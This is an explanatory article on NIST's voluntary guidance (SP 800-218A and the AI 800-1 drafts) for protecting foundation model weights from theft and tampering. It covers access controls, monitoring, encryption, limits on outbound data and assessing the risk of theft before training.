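# NIST guidance on protecting the weights of foundation models: SP 800-218A and the AI 800-1 drafts

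## What the two NIST documents are and why they cover model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and knows the model's architecture (the layout of the calculations that use the numbers) can run or alter the model without the developer. Two documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, give developers voluntary guidance on keeping weights from being stolen. SP 800-218A adds AI to NIST's general guidance on building secure software. NIST AI 800-1 concerns the deliberate misuse of highly capable models and has two public drafts, from July 2024 and January 2025.

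### What a thief gains

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in successive layers, and converts the result into probabilities for the next fragment of text. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. The weights therefore hold most of what a developer pays for in a training run, yet they can fit on a portable drive. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes.

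A developer that keeps a model's weights private usually sells access through an API, which lets customers send requests to the model on the developer's machines. The developer can log requests and screen them for signs of misuse, cap how much a customer uses, close an account, or withdraw the model. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests, and customers can try to get around those refusals only through the requests they send.

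Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a unit within NIST, makes this point in several places in the first draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It notes that malicious actors who operate a model independently avoid the developer's monitoring, and that the developer then has few ways to respond to what they do. Once weights are widely available, the options for rolling the model back or stopping further copies are "severely limited". The holder of the weights can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new data) until it complies with requests it used to refuse.

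The institute wrote most of this about weights that a developer publishes on purpose. The same mechanics apply to a stolen copy, though the scale may differ. The thief might keep the copy private and be its only unsupervised user, or post it online for anyone with the hardware to run.

Stealing a model's weights does not necessarily lead to public harm. In the same draft, NIST cautions that an attack on public safety often requires physical infrastructure, a means of distribution or complicated work in the physical world, and that bad actors may already have tools that serve them better than a foundation model would. If a stolen model adds little to what criminals can already do, the loss is mostly commercial. The public's interest in keeping weights secret therefore varies greatly from one model to the next, and any guidance on protecting them has to deal with that variation.

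### The executive order behind both documents

Both documents originate in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023 and the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Section 4.1(a) required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, to produce several pieces of guidance within 270 days. These included a "companion resource" to NIST's framework for secure software development, with practices for generative AI and dual-use foundation models, and guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models. The request for guidelines appears in a paragraph about red-teaming,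 which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.

The models at issue are those the order defines as dual-use foundation models. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (including its weights), and can be used in many contexts. It also performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and enabling powerful automated cyberattacks.

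Two parts of this definition suit the problem of theft rather well. It covers a model that is harmless as shipped but that someone with the weights could quickly retrain for harmful uses. It also covers a model that the developer offers to users only behind technical safeguards. In effect, the definition describes the model as a thief would have it. The size threshold is cruder. The institute acknowledges in both drafts of AI 800-1 that many smaller, specialized models are also open to harmful misuse, but the guidance leaves them out.

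Neither of the two requests to NIST mentions weights, but they come up in two other places in the Federal Register text. One is section 4.2, which required companies developing potential dual-use foundation models to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures they took to protect them. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not set a required level of protection for the weights. The neighbouring item required companies to report how they protected the integrity of the training process "against sophisticated threats", but the item on weights has no such phrase.

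Section 4.6 of the order deals with weights that anyone can download. Biden asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back, reasoning that open weights bring substantial benefits to innovation but also security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. The order thus left open whether developers should keep weights secret, and guidance on theft matters to those who have decided to do so.

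### SP 800-218A and the framework it extends

The framework that needed a companion is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST SP 800-218. It is a set of practices for building software with fewer security holes, general enough to fit any kind of software, and its current form for this purpose is version 1.1, of 2022. The practices fall into four groups:

- Prepare the Organization: settle the security requirements, assign roles, train staff, choose tools and secure the environments in which developers work.
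- Protect Software: keep code from theft and tampering, give buyers a way to check that a release is genuine, and archive each release.
- Produce Well-Secured Software: design against the likely threats, review and test the code, and ship it with safe default settings.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities: look for flaws on an ongoing basis, fix them in order of risk and trace their causes.

Each practice breaks down into tasks. A Community Profile is a version of the framework adapted to one use, and *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is a profile for the development of AI models. It keeps most of the SSDF's practices and tasks, rewords some and adds a few. It gives every task a priority of high, medium or low, and most tasks also come with advice specific to AI. A "recommendation" is something an organization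 should do, a "consideration" is something it should think about doing, and a "note" only gives information. Organizations should use the profile together with the SSDF. Booth and colleagues describe the profile as a starting point rather than a checklist, and they expect each organization to adapt or drop items based on risk, cost and feasibility.

A software framework needs additions for weights partly because AI blurs the usual line between a system's code and its data. Developers write source code line by line and can track every version, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and the record of how they were produced is often incomplete. For such parts of a model, SP 800-218A recommends following secure practices as far as possible and documenting whatever those practices do not cover.

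SSDF 1.1 had no task for protecting model weights. SP 800-218A added a high-priority task to the Protect Software group for protecting weights from unauthorized access and modification. Preventing modification matters as much as preventing access, because changing the weights changes what the model does, and some models are so complex that they are hard to inspect thoroughly. A developer that publishes its weights no longer needs to keep them secret, but it still has reason to make sure that the published version is the one it trained.

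Six security specialists wrote SP 800-218A. Booth, Souppaya and one colleague belong to NIST's Computer Security Division, and another belongs to its Applied Cybersecurity Division. Martin Stanley is from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, and Karen Scarfone is from the firm Scarfone Cybersecurity. Souppaya and Scarfone had also co-written the SSDF. After a workshop in January 2024, NIST published a draft on April 29 and took comments until June 2. It released the final version on July 26, 270 days after Biden signed the order.

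### AI 800-1 and its two drafts

NIST announced the first draft of AI 800-1 on the same day, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), and accepted comments until September 9. The second draft followed on January 15, 2025, with comments open until March 15. NIST's announcement of that draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, credits more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society with comments on the first. Of the two documents, NIST finished only SP 800-218A in 2024.

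The U.S. AI Safety Institute is the listed author of both drafts, and no individuals are named on the title page. Before the second draft, the President added to the institute's mandate under the executive order. A National Security Memorandum of October 24, 2024, directed it to issue guidance for developers on testing, evaluating and managing the risks of dual-use foundation models.

AI 800-1 covers misuse risk, the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), explicitly measures this risk by combining the probability of a harm with its size. Accidental harm is outside the scope. The institute sets seven objectives for developers, from identifying possible misuse before they build a model to monitoring it in use and disclosing how they managed the risk. Weight security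 falls under the objective of protecting the model from unauthorized access. Keeping weights secret is therefore one of several ways to prevent misuse, along with measures such as refusal training and screening requests.

### Where the two documents divide the work

SP 800-218A covers the development of a model: gathering the data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating the model, and building it into other software. It excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, in line with the SSDF and the executive order. This limits its usefulness for protecting weights, because while a company sells access to a model, the machines that answer customers' requests hold a copy of the weights, and SP 800-218A does not cover running those machines. The objectives in AI 800-1, by contrast, apply across the whole life of a model.

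SP 800-218A is also narrower in that it covers only cybersecurity risk. It lists the theft of weights among the threats a developer should plan for, along with poisoned training data and misconfigured data pipelines, but does not discuss what a thief might do with the model afterwards. The AI 800-1 drafts start with that misuse. They call for developers to describe who might misuse a model, for which task and with what result, and then judge how much theft of the weights would add to the danger.

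The U.S. AI Safety Institute connects the two documents in the second draft of AI 800-1, which refers developers to the SSDF and to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, for help in estimating how likely unauthorized access is. A developer could take its list of precautions from SP 800-218A and its reasons for taking them from AI 800-1, but it would still need a way to tell when it has taken enough.

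SP 800-218A recommends "risk-proportionate" additional security around model weights, and the second draft of AI 800-1 calls for security practices "commensurate with risk". On this approach, a model that could help someone make a pathogen deserves stronger protection than one that could not. But a developer can keep adding to its defences as its models grow more dangerous and still be unable to stop the most likely thief, because locks and access rules that would defeat a criminal gang may do very little against a foreign intelligence service.

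The other approach starts with the attacker. A developer names the attacker it means to stop and adds protections until that attacker should fail. The security levels that RAND, a research institute, has proposed for model weights follow this idea. This gives the developer something definite to test against, but deciding which attackers a particular model is worth defending against still requires some estimate of the model's danger. AI 800-1 also has developers consider the motives and sophistication of possible attackers, so it contains elements of both approaches. The two can call for different amounts of protection, which raises the question of whether the model's danger or the attacker's capability should determine the level of protection.

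## The controls SP 800-218A recommends for model weights

Most of SP 800-218A is a long table, and a handful of its rows contain nearly everything the profile recommends for model weights. The phrase "risk-proportionate" comes from one item in that table.

### How to read the table

Each row of the table covers one task and gives the practice it belongs to, its wording, a priority, AI-specific advice, and pointers to related documents. The item on risk-proportionate security is labeled PS.1.3.R4. PS is the SSDF's Protect Software group, and PS.1 is the practice of protecting code and data from unauthorized access and tampering. PS.1.3 is the task that covers model weights and configuration parameters, and R4 is the fourth recommendation under it. Considerations are labeled with a C instead of an R, and notes with an N.

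PS.1.3 has a High priority and is one of six tasks, out of 48 in the table, tagged "Not part of SSDF 1.1". Its row refers to only one other document, through LLM10, the entry for model theft in OWASP's list of ten common weaknesses in language-model applications. OWASP is a non-profit foundation for software security.

Some rows have no advice specific to AI, and for those the developer relies on the general framework. PO.5.2, which covers the machines that designers, developers and testers work on, has a Medium priority and no additions for AI, although an engineer's laptop with a live login to the training cluster is an obvious way to reach the weights.

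### Separation, monitoring and least privilege

PS.1.3 has four recommendations, and R1 is to keep weights separate from the data used to train, test and fine-tune the model. Many people and programs need access to the training data, for example to clean it or add to it. If the weights are stored elsewhere, a break-in at the data store does not by itself expose them. The separation cannot be complete, because a training job reads the data and writes the weights, so an attacker who controls the job can get at both.

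Under R2, a developer continuously monitors the integrity of the weights and, if the model is closed (its weights are private), their confidentiality too. Monitoring confidentiality largely means watching who reads the files and where large amounts of data go. Monitoring does not in itself prevent theft. Copying out a 140-gigabyte file takes about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, so an alert that someone reads the next morning comes too late. A thief who copies the same file at one megabyte per second needs about 39 hours but is harder to detect, because the traffic might pass for routine activity.

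Monitoring does more to protect the integrity of weights than their confidentiality. A developer that finds someone has altered its weights can restore a clean copy if it has one, but it has no comparable remedy once someone has copied them.

Least privilege, in R3, means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. This reduces the number of accounts worth stealing, but it does little to protect the accounts that do need access, such as those of storage administrators or the training software. A capable attacker would target these accounts. SP 800-218A limits this recommendation to access "during development".

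### The risk-proportionate additions

R4 covers any security a developer adds beyond these basics, such as encryption, cryptographic hashes, digital signatures, multi-party authorization and air-gapped environments.

Encryption makes a file unreadable without the key, which protects the weights if someone steals a disk or finds a backup exposed on the internet. But processors ordinarily need the weights in readable form to calculate with them, so encryption in storage does not protect the copy loaded into memory. An intruder who controls the machine can read that copy, and an intruder who has the key can read the weights anywhere. NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a draft on confidential computing, describes ways to keep data encrypted in memory and during use. R4 specifies only "encryption", so a developer can satisfy it by encrypting its disks.

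A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a developer that records the hash when it saves its weights can compute it again later to check whether anyone has altered the file. A hash can't show whether someone has copied the weights, because the copy has the same hash as the original. It might help a developer recognize its own weights if someone posts them online, but a thief can prevent this by changing a single weight. The check also depends on storing the recorded hash safely, because an intruder who can replace both the weights and the hash can avoid detection.

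Digital signatures deal with that last weakness. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who swaps the weights can compute a new hash but cannot sign it without the private key. However, an intruder who gets into the signing system can produce a valid signature for the altered file. Signatures also do not prevent theft, because a thief can run a model without checking who signed it.

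Multi-party authorization requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action, such as exporting a set of weights. It stops an employee acting alone or an outsider who has stolen one login. It fails if the approvers collude, or if one approves requests without reading them. It also fails against an attacker who exploits a flaw in the underlying machine, because that attacker never has to file a request.

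An air-gapped environment has no network connection to the outside, so a remote attacker needs a person or a device to carry the data across the gap. People with physical access remain a danger, as does equipment tampered with before delivery. A model that answers customers over the internet cannot be air-gapped, so the method suits archives and early testing better than commercial use.

Only three of the five examples address theft, because hashes and signatures guard only against tampering. SP 800-218A does not match any of the five to a level of risk or specify which should be used together.

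### Who may handle the weights

PS.1.1 also has a High priority and keeps its wording from SSDF 1.1, which calls for storing all forms of code so that only authorized people, tools and services have access. The profile adds weights to what belongs in secure code storage, along with models, pipelines (the automated sequences of steps that prepare data and train models) and reward models. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, so anyone who tampers with it can influence what the other model learns. The profile recommends storing reward models separately.

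R4 under PS.1.1 is the profile's most demanding firm recommendation against theft. It reads, in full, "Permit indirect access only to model weights." SP 800-218A does not define indirect access, but it presumably means that staff work through a service that loads the weights, runs the task they request and returns the result without giving them the file. A researcher could, for example, prompt the model or start a fine-tuning run without having a copy of the weights.

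How well this protects the weights depends on what the service accepts. AI research often involves running new code directly on a model's internals. If the service runs any code submitted to it, a researcher, or someone who has stolen a researcher's login, can copy the weights out with a few lines. A service that allows only a short list of approved operations is much safer, but researchers will find it slow and restrictive.

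The profile goes further in C1, which is to consider preventing all human access to the weights. Read strictly, this would rule out even indirect access, which can hardly be intended for a model under development, because people have to test it. A more workable reading is that only automated systems handle the files, with no exception for administrators. An insider would then have to compromise one of those systems, which is harder than copying a file and more likely to leave traces. The engineers who write and maintain the automation would still have considerable power over the weights.

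Another consideration, C2, is to require that all model development take place in environments the organization has approved. None of the other controls here can protect weights on a contractor's workstation or in a personal cloud account, so it is odd that C2 is only a consideration. PO.5.1 has a firm recommendation to store "sensitive data used during AI model development" only in approved environments, but it is unclear whether weights count as such data.

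### The machines around the weights

File access rules depend on the machines that enforce them. PO.5 covers software development environments, such as those for training, testing and distributing models. Task PO.5.1, rated High priority, is to separate and protect each environment so that a break-in at one does not give access to another. SP 800-218A lists isolation, segmentation, containment and access through APIs as ways to separate the environments in which models run.

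Several recommendations under PO.5.1 cover places where weights are stored or pass through. A developer should apply least privilege to its training pipelines and to its model registry, which holds successive versions of its models. It should also monitor the registry for changes to models and search every environment for "plaintext secrets", meaning unencrypted passwords and keys. Someone who found a key to the weight storage in a script could get the weights despite the encryption that PS.1.3 recommends.

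PO.5.1 is also relevant to a kind of theft that doesn't require access to the weights. Someone can send a model a very large number of requests and train another model to imitate the answers. Monitoring and limiting how much each user can request, as PO.5.1 recommends, makes this slower and easier to notice. But the recommendation covers "AI model users during model development", who are mostly staff and testers, while the people most likely to copy a model this way are customers.

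PO.5.3 is new in the profile and has a High priority. It recommends that the developer continuously monitor how software behaves in its development environments, including every component that hosts weights, with tools that raise an alert when activity around a model "passes a risk threshold". Monitoring can flag unusual behaviour that access rules permit, such as an authorised employee reading forty checkpoints in one night. The developer has to choose the threshold itself. Training jobs move weights all the time, so a threshold low enough to detect slow theft would also produce many false alarms.

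### Planning for theft, and signing what is released

PW.1.1, a High-priority task, is to use risk modeling, in which a developer works out how someone might attack its software, including by stealing weights. Risk modeling is mainly useful early, while the developer can still decide where to save checkpoints and how many copies to keep. The profile lists kinds of attack but not kinds of attacker, so a developer could complete the exercise with a careless employee in mind and never consider a foreign intelligence service. The profile includes updating the exercise for later versions of a model only as a consideration, even though a newer, more capable version may attract more determined thieves.

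PS.2.1 also recommends that developers give whoever acquires the model hashes or signatures for the model, its components and its documentation, and that they sign any changes. The priority is Medium. This is most useful for models with open weights, since anyone can repost an altered copy under the original name. It does not keep closed weights secret.

PS.3.1, a Low-priority task, calls for archiving each software release. An archive that includes the weights is another complete copy that could be stolen. The Low priority applies to making the archive, while protecting it still falls under the High-priority tasks PS.1.1 and PS.1.3.

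Under PS.3.2, the profile recommends tracking models trained on sensitive data, such as health records, and deciding whether to restrict access to people already cleared for that data. This is perhaps the closest the profile comes to a concrete test for who may use a model. The test concerns the privacy of the training data, and the profile has no equivalent for models that could help someone build a weapon.

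### One checkpoint from training to release

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a developer saves during or at the end of training. Suppose a company with a closed model saves a checkpoint on its training cluster, enters it in the registry and passes it to a team that tests it for dangerous abilities. The company then decides to sell access to the model. PW.1.1 applies before all these steps, when the company works out what might go wrong.

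| Where the checkpoint is | What might go wrong | Tasks that apply |
|---|---|---|
| In memory on the training cluster | An intruder takes over the training job and reads the weights | PO.5.1 (separate the cluster, restrict the pipeline); PO.5.3 (monitor the machines) |
| In storage | Someone copies the file or a backup of it | PS.1.1 (least privilege, indirect access only); PS.1.3 (keep it apart from training data, encrypt it, record a hash) |
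| In the registry | Someone downloads it, or replaces it with an altered version | PO.5.1 (restrict the registry, monitor changes); PS.1.3 (monitor confidentiality and integrity); PS.2.1 (sign changes); PS.3.2 (record its origin) |
| On the evaluation machines | A tester keeps a copy, or the team unknowingly tests an altered version | PS.1.1 (indirect access only); PS.1.3 (check the hash or signature); PO.5.1 (isolate the machines, limit use); PO.5.3 (monitor them) |
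| In the release archive | An intruder finds a copy that nobody watches closely | PS.3.1 (archive it securely); PS.1.1 and PS.1.3, as for other storage |
| On the servers that answer customers | An intruder reads the weights from memory | None, because operation is out of scope |

These controls are hardest to follow during evaluation. To find out what a thief could do with a model, testers may need to change its weights by fine-tuning it until it stops refusing. The company can give them a copy of the weights, which goes against the recommendation of indirect access, or build a fine-tuning service for them, which takes time and money. If the testers work for another organization, the company also has to decide whether to let the weights leave its own machines. The only guidance in PS.1.1 on this decision is the consideration about approved environments.

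The checkpoint itself can also endanger the evaluation machines. Some file formats for weights can contain code that runs when a machine loads the file, so an attacker who slips code into a checkpoint can take control of a machine that has the weights in memory. In task PW.6.1, SP 800-218A suggests that developers consider safer ways of storing models. This is one of the profile's five Low-priority tasks, though in this case it protects against theft as well as tampering.

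### What changed after the April 2024 draft

Several of the controls on this path are missing from the April draft as OpenPolicy (2024) reproduced it. OpenPolicy, a company that connects technology firms with policymakers, copied most of the draft item by item in its comments to NIST and added its own proposed wording.

The draft of PS.1.1 already includes the suggestion to consider preventing all human access. The final version keeps it and adds a firm recommendation to permit indirect access only. The draft of PS.1.3.R4 lists encryption, multi-party authorization and air gaps, but not hashes or signatures. PO.5.1 grew most, from two items in the draft to seven in the final version. The additions include least privilege for pipelines and registries, monitoring of changes to models, and searches for plaintext secrets.

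The draft of PO.5.1 recommended limits on requests from AI model users in general, but NIST later narrowed it by adding the words "during model development". The change fits the profile's scope, but it removed a recommendation that a developer could have applied to its paying customers.

The changes strengthened protection against both theft and tampering, but it is hard to tell who prompted them. NIST (2024) listed at least 25 submissions on the draft, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Oracle and the campaign group Control AI. Booth and colleagues thank the commenters collectively and do not link any change to a particular submission.

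OpenPolicy's own proposals for weights had little effect, and the final items on weights contain none of its wording. It wanted to add references to tools in many places, such as a recommendation that developers keep weights apart from training data "utilizing segregation and monitoring tools". It proposed no change to R4 of PS.1.3. OpenPolicy works with several young security companies, and throughout its letter it argues for the kind of automated tools such companies develop.

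Other comments relate less directly to weights. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, urged NIST to keep a risk-based approach flexible enough for many uses, and NIST did. The summary of BSA's recommendations contains nothing specific to weights, and neither does the letter from M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse. M3AAWG wanted more detail on supply chains because most organizations will get their AI from someone else. IBM wanted the profile to specify which recommendations are the responsibility of the company that makes a model, the company that builds it into a product, and the customer (Livesay, 2024, *IBM to NIST*).

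IBM's point matters for weights because several organizations may hold copies of them. The final version of SP 800-218A acknowledges that one company may produce a model and another host it. It suggests a contract that assigns each task to a party and specifies how each party will attest that it has done its tasks. The table does not divide the tasks by role.

### What a High priority means

The priorities in SP 800-218A rank tasks against each other and are not levels of protection. A High-priority task is "critically important for AI model development security compared to other tasks". A Medium task directly supports that security, and a Low task is beneficial but generally no more important than most others. The rankings indicate where a developer with limited time might begin. By a count of the table, 21 tasks are High, 22 are Medium and five are Low.

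PS.1.3 has High priority whether the model sorts customer complaints or could help design a pathogen. The rating is also the same whether a developer encrypts one storage folder or requires three people to approve every use of the weights. A company that has completed every High-priority task has probably taken many useful steps, but a customer or regulator could not infer from this which thieves the company could stop. The rating applies to the whole task, so the optional idea of barring all human access is rated High along with the recommendation of least privilege.

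These rankings are also suggestions, and organizations can change them just as they can adapt or drop individual items. There is a good case for this flexibility, because the profile's readers include small firms that build products on other companies' models, and an air gap would be unreasonable for most of them. A fixed list would be either too weak for the largest AI companies or unworkable for nearly everyone else.

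But developers whose weights would be most dangerous if stolen have the same freedom. A company could decide that indirect access slows its researchers too much, drop that recommendation, and still claim to follow the profile. SP 800-218A sets no minimum that a developer of a highly capable model should meet regardless of the burden. PO.3.3, which calls for tools to produce evidence of the practices a developer follows, might make an omission easier to see but cannot prevent one.

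SP 800-218A adds no implementation examples of its own, which makes its recommendations harder to follow closely. In SSDF 1.1, these examples are single sentences that suggest a way to carry out a task. SP 800-218A describes its recommendations as the "what" and such examples as the "how", and NIST was considering adding examples in a later version. The gap is tolerable for encryption, because engineers have plenty of other guidance. But one example for indirect access would have settled whether a service that runs any code a researcher submits is good enough.

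### The copies on inference servers

The last row of the checkpoint table shows the most serious gap. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, and a popular model needs many machines to do it, often in data centres that belong to another company. These machines hold many copies of the weights, normally unencrypted in memory, while they process text from strangers. Customers connect to the service over the internet, so a developer cannot cut it off from the internet as it can a training cluster, although it can put other machines between the customers and the machines that hold the weights.

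A few items in the profile could apply to these servers if read broadly. PS.1.1 recommends minimizing direct access to models wherever an organization stores or executes them. PO.1.2 recommends that a developer's security requirements cover the operation of models as well as their development. But a note above the table repeats that the profile excludes deployment and operation, so a developer could fairly conclude that even these items cover only the models it runs internally.

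The profile covers a checkpoint while staff evaluate it on the company's servers, but not once the company loads the same file onto other servers for customers to use. The weights are worth just as much to a thief there, and more people can send requests to the machine. Excluding operation is reasonable in a guide to writing software, since the people who build a program often hand it to others to run. But an AI company that sells access to a closed model usually remains responsible for the weights during both development and operation.

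When NIST published the profile in July 2024, developers who wanted its guidance on securing inference servers had to use general documents such as SP 800-53. They could also write protections into their contracts with the companies hosting their models. NIST has since begun to address these machines directly in a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats to data centres used for training and inference. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft treats security in shared data centres as a joint responsibility of operators, tenants and model owners, but puts more emphasis on what operators should do.

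## How the July 2024 draft tied theft risk to the decision to build a model

In the first draft of AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that a developer estimate, before training a model, how likely someone is to steal it. Under this part of the guidance, Objective 3, "Manage the risks of model theft", the developer then compares the resulting risk with the most it is willing to accept, and adjusts or halts its plans if the risk is too high. The guidance is voluntary, and the institute describes its objectives as "aspirational", so no company has to stop. SP 800-218A has no similar recommendation, since it covers how to guard a model's weights once a developer has decided to build the model.

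The draft defines model theft broadly. The term covers unauthorized access to information, such as weights or code, that substantially helps someone recreate the model or its "capabilities of concern" (abilities that could enable serious harm to the public). It also covers getting past security to use the model without permission, such as by breaking into an internal server to run an unreleased model, even if the intruder copies nothing.

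### From threat profiles to a decision

Objective 3 relies on the developer's work under Objectives 1 and 2, which cover anticipating misuse and planning for it. The table uses invented figures for an imaginary company planning a more capable model.

| Practice | What the developer works out | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Threat profiles | A small extremist group uses the model to solve problems in making a toxin |
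| 1.2 | The harm if misuse succeeds, and how often someone might try | Many deaths, but few groups would try |
| 1.3 | The model's likely capabilities | Better than the last model at laboratory problems, but nobody knows by how much |
| 2.1 | A threshold of unacceptable risk for each profile | More than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a stolen copy leads to an attack |
| 2.2 | Security goals and a timeline | Two people must approve any export of weights, starting in six months |
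| 3.1 | The risk of theft by each actor | The group cannot break in, but it might recruit an employee |
| 3.2 | Whether to proceed, adjust or halt | Depends on the comparison with the threshold |

Under Practice 1.2, the company should estimate how much the model would help the group compared with other models and tools available to the group. The company should also consider whether something else, such as controls on the ingredients, would prevent the harm.

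The threshold depends partly on the model's potential benefits, which developers weigh against misuse risks under Practice 2.1. A company that expects its model to speed up medical research may therefore accept more risk than one that sells an entertainment chatbot.

The timeline matters because security can be slow to build. A company can buy equipment in a few months, but ending its researchers' direct access to the weights may take longer than training the next model. Practice 2.2 therefore includes planning what to do if misuse risk becomes unacceptable before adequate security is ready.

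### Estimating the risk of theft

Under Practice 3.1, the developer assesses the risk of theft by each actor based on that actor's resources, motivations, tactics and sophistication. These factors can point to different levels of risk. A criminal gang may be able to steal a model but expect to make more money from ransomware, and an extremist group may badly want the model but have nobody who can break into a data centre. For this step the institute cites RAND's 2024 report on securing weights. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, that report estimates how feasible each of 38 kinds of attack is for different attackers.

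The developer should also consider insiders who act alone or help an outside attacker. This can change the estimate a lot, because the extremist group in the example needs no hackers if it can persuade one employee with access to the weights.

To assess the risk of theft, the developer can check how well it follows good cybersecurity practice and hire red teams and penetration testers to test its defenses. A successful break-in shows that the weights are vulnerable, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that they are secure, because the testers may have had only three weeks and may not have been allowed to bribe anyone. When red teams test a model's safeguards against misuse, the institute recommends comparing their expertise, resources and time with those of a real attacker. It does not repeat this advice for security testing, although the comparison is just as important there.

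Assessing actors one at a time can also make theft look less dangerous than it is. A foreign intelligence service may be able to steal the weights but gain little from them, because its government already has weapons experts. The extremist group would gain a lot but cannot steal them, so the risk from each actor looks modest on its own. But if the intelligence service steals the weights and then loses control of them, the group can download a copy. A careful developer could write a threat profile for this chain of events, but Practice 3.1 does not prompt developers to do so.

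### The comparison before training

Under Practice 3.2, the developer combines the model's estimated capabilities of concern with the probability of theft to get the overall misuse risk from theft. The institute does not specify how to combine them, and the simplest way is to multiply. If the company puts the chance of theft at 5 percent a year and the chance that a theft leads to an attack at 2 percent, the combined risk is 0.1 percent a year, or 1 in 1,000, which is just within the threshold.

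Now suppose the company plans a more capable model and thinks a stolen copy would be twice as likely to lead to an attack. The risk rises to 1 in 500, above the threshold. The company could improve its security to halve the chance of theft to 2.5 percent, then reassess the risk and go ahead. It could also change the model. Otherwise it should halt development until the risk of theft is back within its threshold. The second draft keeps this rule in a shorter form.

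Some safeguards still limit harm after a model is stolen. The institute's list of possible safeguards includes filtering dangerous material, such as biological sequence data, out of the training data. A stolen copy would then never have learned from that material. The list also includes training methods that make it harder to remove safeguards by fine-tuning. Screening customers' requests, by contrast, has no effect on a copy run elsewhere. The institute suggests that if the available safeguards are not enough, taking theft into account, it may be appropriate to change the plan significantly or not develop the model.

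The developer should repeat the comparison periodically and before any decision that may significantly increase the model's capabilities of concern. Such decisions might include extending a training run or fine-tuning the model on specialist scientific data.

### Reliance on confidentiality

A model relies on confidentiality if its misuse risk is acceptable only while outsiders do not have its weights. The July 2024 draft of AI 800-1 recommends developing such a model only when the developer has sufficiently mitigated the risk of theft.

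A company can test whether a planned model's safety depends on keeping the weights secret by imagining that it had posted them online. If the misuse risk would still be acceptable, a theft would hurt the company more than the public; otherwise, the public's safety depends on the company's security. The test applies even to a model that the company considers too dangerous to sell and uses only for internal research.

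Good safeguards on an API can make a company rely more on keeping its model's weights secret. If its refusals and monitoring work well, the company can safely sell access to a more dangerous model than it otherwise could. But those safeguards do not constrain someone who steals the weights, so the gap between what a customer and a thief can do with the model grows.

The rule applies before training because thieves can steal weights before a release. A training run produces checkpoints, and a late one may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Objective 5 of the draft covers decisions to give more people access, for example through an API. A company that decides against a release under Objective 5 still has the weights, and would have to protect them for as long as it keeps them or delete a model it has already paid to train.

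The AI company Anthropic had drawn a similar distinction a year earlier. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) separated "deployment risks", which come from using a model, from "containment risks", which come from "merely possessing" one. One example of containment risk was a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction if stolen. Containment measures governed when Anthropic could train a model or continue training it, and the company pledged to pause training before a model's capabilities outstripped them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft cites the policy as a source on threat profiles, not for the halt rule.

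Anthropic's version relied on testing the model during training. A test of a real checkpoint is better evidence than a forecast, but the company has to be willing to stop a run it has already paid for. The institute recommends both a forecast before training and further checks during it. This seems sensible, because a forecast takes few resources and can prevent the worst mistakes, while later tests can correct it.

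### Security in proportion to misuse risk

Under Practice 3.3, the developer should increase security against theft in proportion to the model's misuse risk and to how much preventing theft matters for managing that risk. The second factor matters because theft does not always make a risky model much more dangerous. If criminals can freely download a similar model from another company, stopping them from stealing this one achieves little for public safety.

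The practice's title sets a stricter standard than the recommendations under it. It refers to security "sufficient to prevent model theft", which no company can guarantee against every attacker. The recommendations call for proportionate security, which is more achievable but may not stop the most likely thief.

Several recommendations overlap with SP 800-218A, including limits on who within the company can access the weights. The institute also suggests adopting existing security standards, such as US government cybersecurity guidance. It adds two examples of protections specific to foundation models, one against large data transfers and one against extraction attacks.

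### Limiting outbound data

Because model weights are so large, limiting data transfer makes them slower to steal. A model with one trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it over a 1 gigabit per second connection takes about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. If the company limits total outbound traffic from the machines holding the weights to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 18.5 days.

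Anthropic introduced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025, when it raised the level of protection for its new model Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being noticed. It also reported that it had to understand how data leaves its internal systems to do this work.

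A company could serve text to many customers within a limit of 10 megabits per second, because text takes up very little space. Ten pages a day per customer, at 500 words a page, come to roughly 30 kilobytes, so the limit is enough for about 3.6 million people, before allowing for busy hours. Images, speech and video need far more bandwidth.

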